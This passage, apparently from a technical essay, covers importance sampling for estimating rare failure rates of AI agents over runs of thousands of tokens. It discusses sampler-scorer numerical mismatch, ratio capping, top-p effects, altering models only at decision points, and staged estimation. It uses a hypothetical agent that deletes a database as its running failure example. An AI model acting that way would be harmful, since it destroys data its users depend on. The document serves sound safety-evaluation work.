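An evaluator could define a coarser state, such as the files in a sandbox and the permissions the agent holds. But two agents with the same files and permissions may have written different plans, which affects what they do next. The evaluator would also have to learn the ratio for each coarse state from weighted samples, and any error in that ratio would cause an error in the failure estimate.

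### The sampler and the scorer disagree

Most evidence on ratios over long outputs comes from reinforcement learning of language models. One program generates the outputs and another recomputes their probabilities for training, because this is faster than using one program for both. The two programs compute slightly different probabilities even with identical model weights, because they round numbers and order arithmetic differently.

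Li and colleagues measured this gap on small Qwen3 models with responses of at most 377 tokens. When the sampler used 8-bit numbers, the gap was about 0.02 nats per token and added up to 8.9 nats on long responses, a factor of about 7,300. With the common 16-bit format BF16, it was below 0.001 nats per token. If the same rates held for 5,000 tokens, the total would be about 100 nats with 8-bit numbers and less than 5 nats with BF16.

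The average gap can also be small when the gap on a single token is large. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports batches with a small average gap but a largest gap near 1.0, and cases where the two programs gave the highest probability to different next tokens.

The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models. These models send each token through a few of many sub-networks, and a rounding error can change which ones. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured ratios in one such model after training. Its figures imply a mean squared ratio of at least 22.9 per token, compared with 1.02 in the two-token example. A few extreme tokens can produce such a high mean, but a run of thousands of tokens is likely to contain some.

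For a failure estimate, the denominator of the weight must be the probability with which the sampling software actually drew each token. An evaluator who samples from the proposal in 8-bit arithmetic but scores the samples in 16-bit uses the wrong denominator. The 8-bit version of a model is also, strictly speaking, a different base model with its own μ, so the numerator should be computed with the version that users get.

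Much of this error is avoidable. Li and colleagues recommend passing the sampled token identifiers to the scorer, because retokenizing the text can split it differently. The *Zero-Mismatch Reference* paper achieved bit-for-bit agreement by running the same model code in both programs and keeping the order of arithmetic the same for every batch size. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) sampled answers of up to 32,000 tokens to competition mathematics questions. In BF16, the gap between whole-response probabilities grew with length. In FP16, which keeps three more bits of precision, the gap was about 24 times smaller.

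Using FP16, Qi and colleagues could train with the plain ratio for a whole response in a context of 8,000 tokens. This is encouraging evidence that a product of thousands of ratios can stay stable, but the two distributions in that work were meant to be identical, while a proposal for failure estimation has to differ from the base model.

A closer comparison is a sampler that keeps old parameters while training changes the model. In Li and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-0.6B, the log ratio of a response then grew by about 0.7 nats per training step. The updates were ordinary training on arithmetic puzzles and weren't meant to make a rare behaviour common. With a larger model, ESS over single-token ratios fell below half after 11 steps, three steps earlier than it would have if the log ratios were normally distributed.

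The experiments also include a real case of under-coverage that a routine check missed. Two of three training runs collapsed, but the KL divergence measured on the old sampler's text stayed in its normal range. The change was visible in the trained model's own responses, where about 90% of the divergence from the original model came from tokens to which the original gave a probability below 0.001.

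### Why the training remedies don't transfer

*Beyond Precision* (2026) calls plain importance sampling infeasible for training on long responses because the ratios become extreme. Trainers usually cap the ratio at a constant C, replacing w with min(w, C), or mask it by discarding samples whose ratio exceeds C. Qi and colleagues used C = 3. Some methods cap the product of all the token ratios, and others weight each token by its own capped ratio. Yu and colleagues point out that a token's own ratio corrects only the choice of that token, not the distribution of the text before it.

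Some bias is acceptable in training if the model improves, since its performance can be measured separately. In a failure estimate, the bias is an error in the answer:

E_q[ min(w, C)·Φ ] = μ − E_q[ max(w − C, 0)·Φ ]

The last term is never negative, so capping can only lower the expected estimate. Capping also removes weight from the failures that the proposal samples too rarely.

In the earlier two-route example, failures through the direct command have weight 2 × 10⁻⁶ and failures through the faulty script have weight 0.9. A cap of 3 leaves both weights unchanged. A cap of 0.01 reduces the variance, but the estimate then converges to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ instead of the true value of 10⁻⁵. Masking at 0.01 removes the script failures, so the estimate converges to 10⁻⁶.

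A capped estimate tends to be too low, but it can still be useful. If even the capped estimate is too high for the model to be safe, restoring the missing weight wouldn't change that conclusion. An evaluator can also plot the estimate against the cap, C. If the estimate keeps rising as C increases, a few heavily weighted outputs contribute much of the total.

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a training method from 2025, instead uses the geometric mean of the token ratios, w^(1/L). This length-normalised ratio stays near 1 even for long responses. Qi and colleagues found that GSPO trained stably for longer than a method with capped token ratios, even though GSPO ignored the sampling software's probabilities. Its stability is therefore not evidence that the normalised ratio corrects for sampling from another distribution.

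Using the length-normalised ratio in a failure estimate would remove nearly all of the correction. Suppose a proposal fails half the time and every failure has a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁶, so the true failure rate μ is 10⁻⁶. If each failure is 5,000 tokens long, its normalised weight is (2 × 10⁻⁶)^(1/5000), or about 0.997. The estimate is then about 0.499, which is almost the same as the proposal's own failure rate.

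### Top-p sampling over thousands of tokens

Many deployed models use top-p sampling. At each step, the software keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen threshold, such as 0.95, discards the rest and rescales the probabilities of the tokens it kept. Qi and colleagues used top-p sampling for benchmark scores but turned it off to compare the two programs, because with it on, the model's raw probabilities differ from those the software uses to draw tokens.

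Top-p sampling can raise or lower μ. Suppose p is 0.95, the base model begins a harmful answer with "Sure" one time in a thousand, and refusals fill the 95% that is kept. Top-p sampling then removes that route to failure. A failure made of fairly probable tokens becomes more likely, because the probabilities of kept tokens are scaled up. If they are multiplied by 1/0.95 at each of 20 tokens, the failure becomes about 2.8 times as likely. The evaluator therefore has to apply the deployed top-p setting to the base model before calculating any weights.

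When the proposal uses top-p sampling but the base model doesn't, length makes the support problem much worse. Suppose top-p removes an average of 0.1% of the base model's probability at each token. After 5,000 tokens, the outputs the proposal can still generate hold only 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, of the base model's probability. If failures lose probability at the same rate, the estimate converges to about 0.7% of μ.

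When only the base model uses top-p, the estimate is still valid, but most of the proposal's long outputs have zero weight because they contain a token that the base model could not have produced. It is better to run both models together and sample the proposal's tokens only from those the base model keeps, giving each a positive probability. The evaluator should record the kept set during sampling, since a rounding difference in a later calculation could exclude a borderline token.

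### Altering the model at a few points

The most direct way to limit the mismatch is to let the base model write nearly all of the output. Model switching does this by using an altered model only for the opening. For an agent, the evaluator could instead use the altered model at decision points spread through the run, such as the first tokens of each tool call, where the agent chooses a command. Any rule for picking these points is valid if it depends only on the text so far.

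Only the decision points then contribute to the weight. At those points, the software can compute both models' distributions and record the two probabilities as it samples. This also avoids most of the discrepancies between sampling and scoring software.

The table gives a rough calculation for 5,000-token runs, assuming that half of the runs sampled from the proposal fail. It also assumes that each log ratio is the sum of many small mismatches, which makes the log ratios roughly normal.

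| Where the proposal differs | In-event mismatch | Samples at the KL threshold | Samples for a relative standard error of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 tokens, 0.01 nats each | 50 nats | 10²² | 5 × 10⁴⁵ |
| 100 tokens, 0.01 nats each | 1 nat | 5 | 1,400 |
| 100 tokens, 0.1 nats each | 10 nats | 44,000 | 10¹¹ |
| Nowhere (naive Monte Carlo, μ = 10⁻⁶) | Not applicable | 10⁶ | 10⁸ |

If the proposal gently alters only 100 tokens of a 5,000-token run, estimating the failure rate is no harder than for a 100-token output. If it alters them ten times as unevenly, reaching 10% precision takes more samples than naive Monte Carlo. Some strong alteration is unavoidable, because raising the failure rate from 10⁻⁶ to 0.5 multiplies it by e^13.1, an average of 0.13 nats per altered token. This boost creates mismatch only if it is larger for some failures than for others.

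The second row also assumes that the failure depends on those 100 tokens. If an agent deletes a database because it misread something 2,000 tokens earlier, altering its choice of command may produce deletions that the base model would hardly ever make. The misreading would stay as rare as before.

Some evidence suggests that small changes to a model mainly affect a few tokens. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, the 1% of tokens with the largest log ratios accounted for 78% of the total after 5 training steps, but only 11% after 40 steps. A heavily altered model is therefore likely to differ from the base model almost everywhere.

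### Calculating the last step

When the last step of a failure is a specific command, the evaluator can use the command's exact probability in place of the 0-or-1 outcome, as Yang and colleagues do for their single-token references.

Suppose 1% of base-model runs reach a point where the agent could delete a database, and the agent then issues the delete command with probability 10⁻⁴. The overall failure probability is μ = 10⁻⁶, so naive Monte Carlo needs about 100 million runs to estimate it with 10% relative error. If the evaluator instead records the command's probability at that point, 9,900 runs are enough, without a proposal distribution or importance weights. The evaluator has to add up the probabilities of every form the command can take, because missing one makes the estimate too low.

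This works less well when the model reasons before acting. The delete command may be almost certain once the model has written "I should clear this table", and almost impossible if it has written nothing like that. The rare event is then the reasoning, which can be worded in too many ways to fit on a short list.

### Estimating a run in stages

An evaluator can also divide the run at milestones, estimate the chance of getting from each one to the next, and multiply the results, as multilevel splitting does with score levels. Importance weights then restart from 1 at each stage. With ten stages of 500 tokens and a mismatch of 0.01 nats per token, the mismatch is 5 nats per stage. If the proposal reaches the next milestone half the time, the threshold is about 300 samples per stage, or 3,000 short runs in total. The relative variances roughly add, so ten independent stages with errors of 10%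 give an overall error of about 32%.

Each stage has to start from situations in the same proportions as the base model would produce. Suppose 90% of the runs that gain database permissions do so by a normal request and 10% through a software bug, and runs that used the bug are 100 times as likely to end in deletion. If the evaluator saves ten starting points at random, there is a 35% chance that none involves the bug, in which case the final estimate is about 11 times too low. Restarting also requires a sandbox that can restore the files and the agent's full context, including any hidden reasoning.

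### A test that would settle more

None of the importance sampling studies described so far checks a failure estimate against a verified reference probability at thousands of tokens. Yang and colleagues' reference probabilities cover outputs of at most 50 tokens. Qi and colleagues use long responses, but they measure the ratio between two versions of the same model, not a failure probability.

A first test could use an agent that almost never calls one of its tools, where the tool's name begins with a distinctive token. The failure would be the first appearance of that token anywhere in the run, including the reasoning. The first-hit estimator could provide a reference estimate from ordinary runs, and ten thousand runs of 5,000 tokens would use 50 million tokens. The evaluator could then estimate the same probability by altering the model only at its tool calls, and compare the two estimates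 at run lengths of 500, 1,000 and 5,000 tokens. If the token usually appears first in the reasoning, the second estimate should be too low, which would show that altering only the tool calls misses the most common route to the failure.
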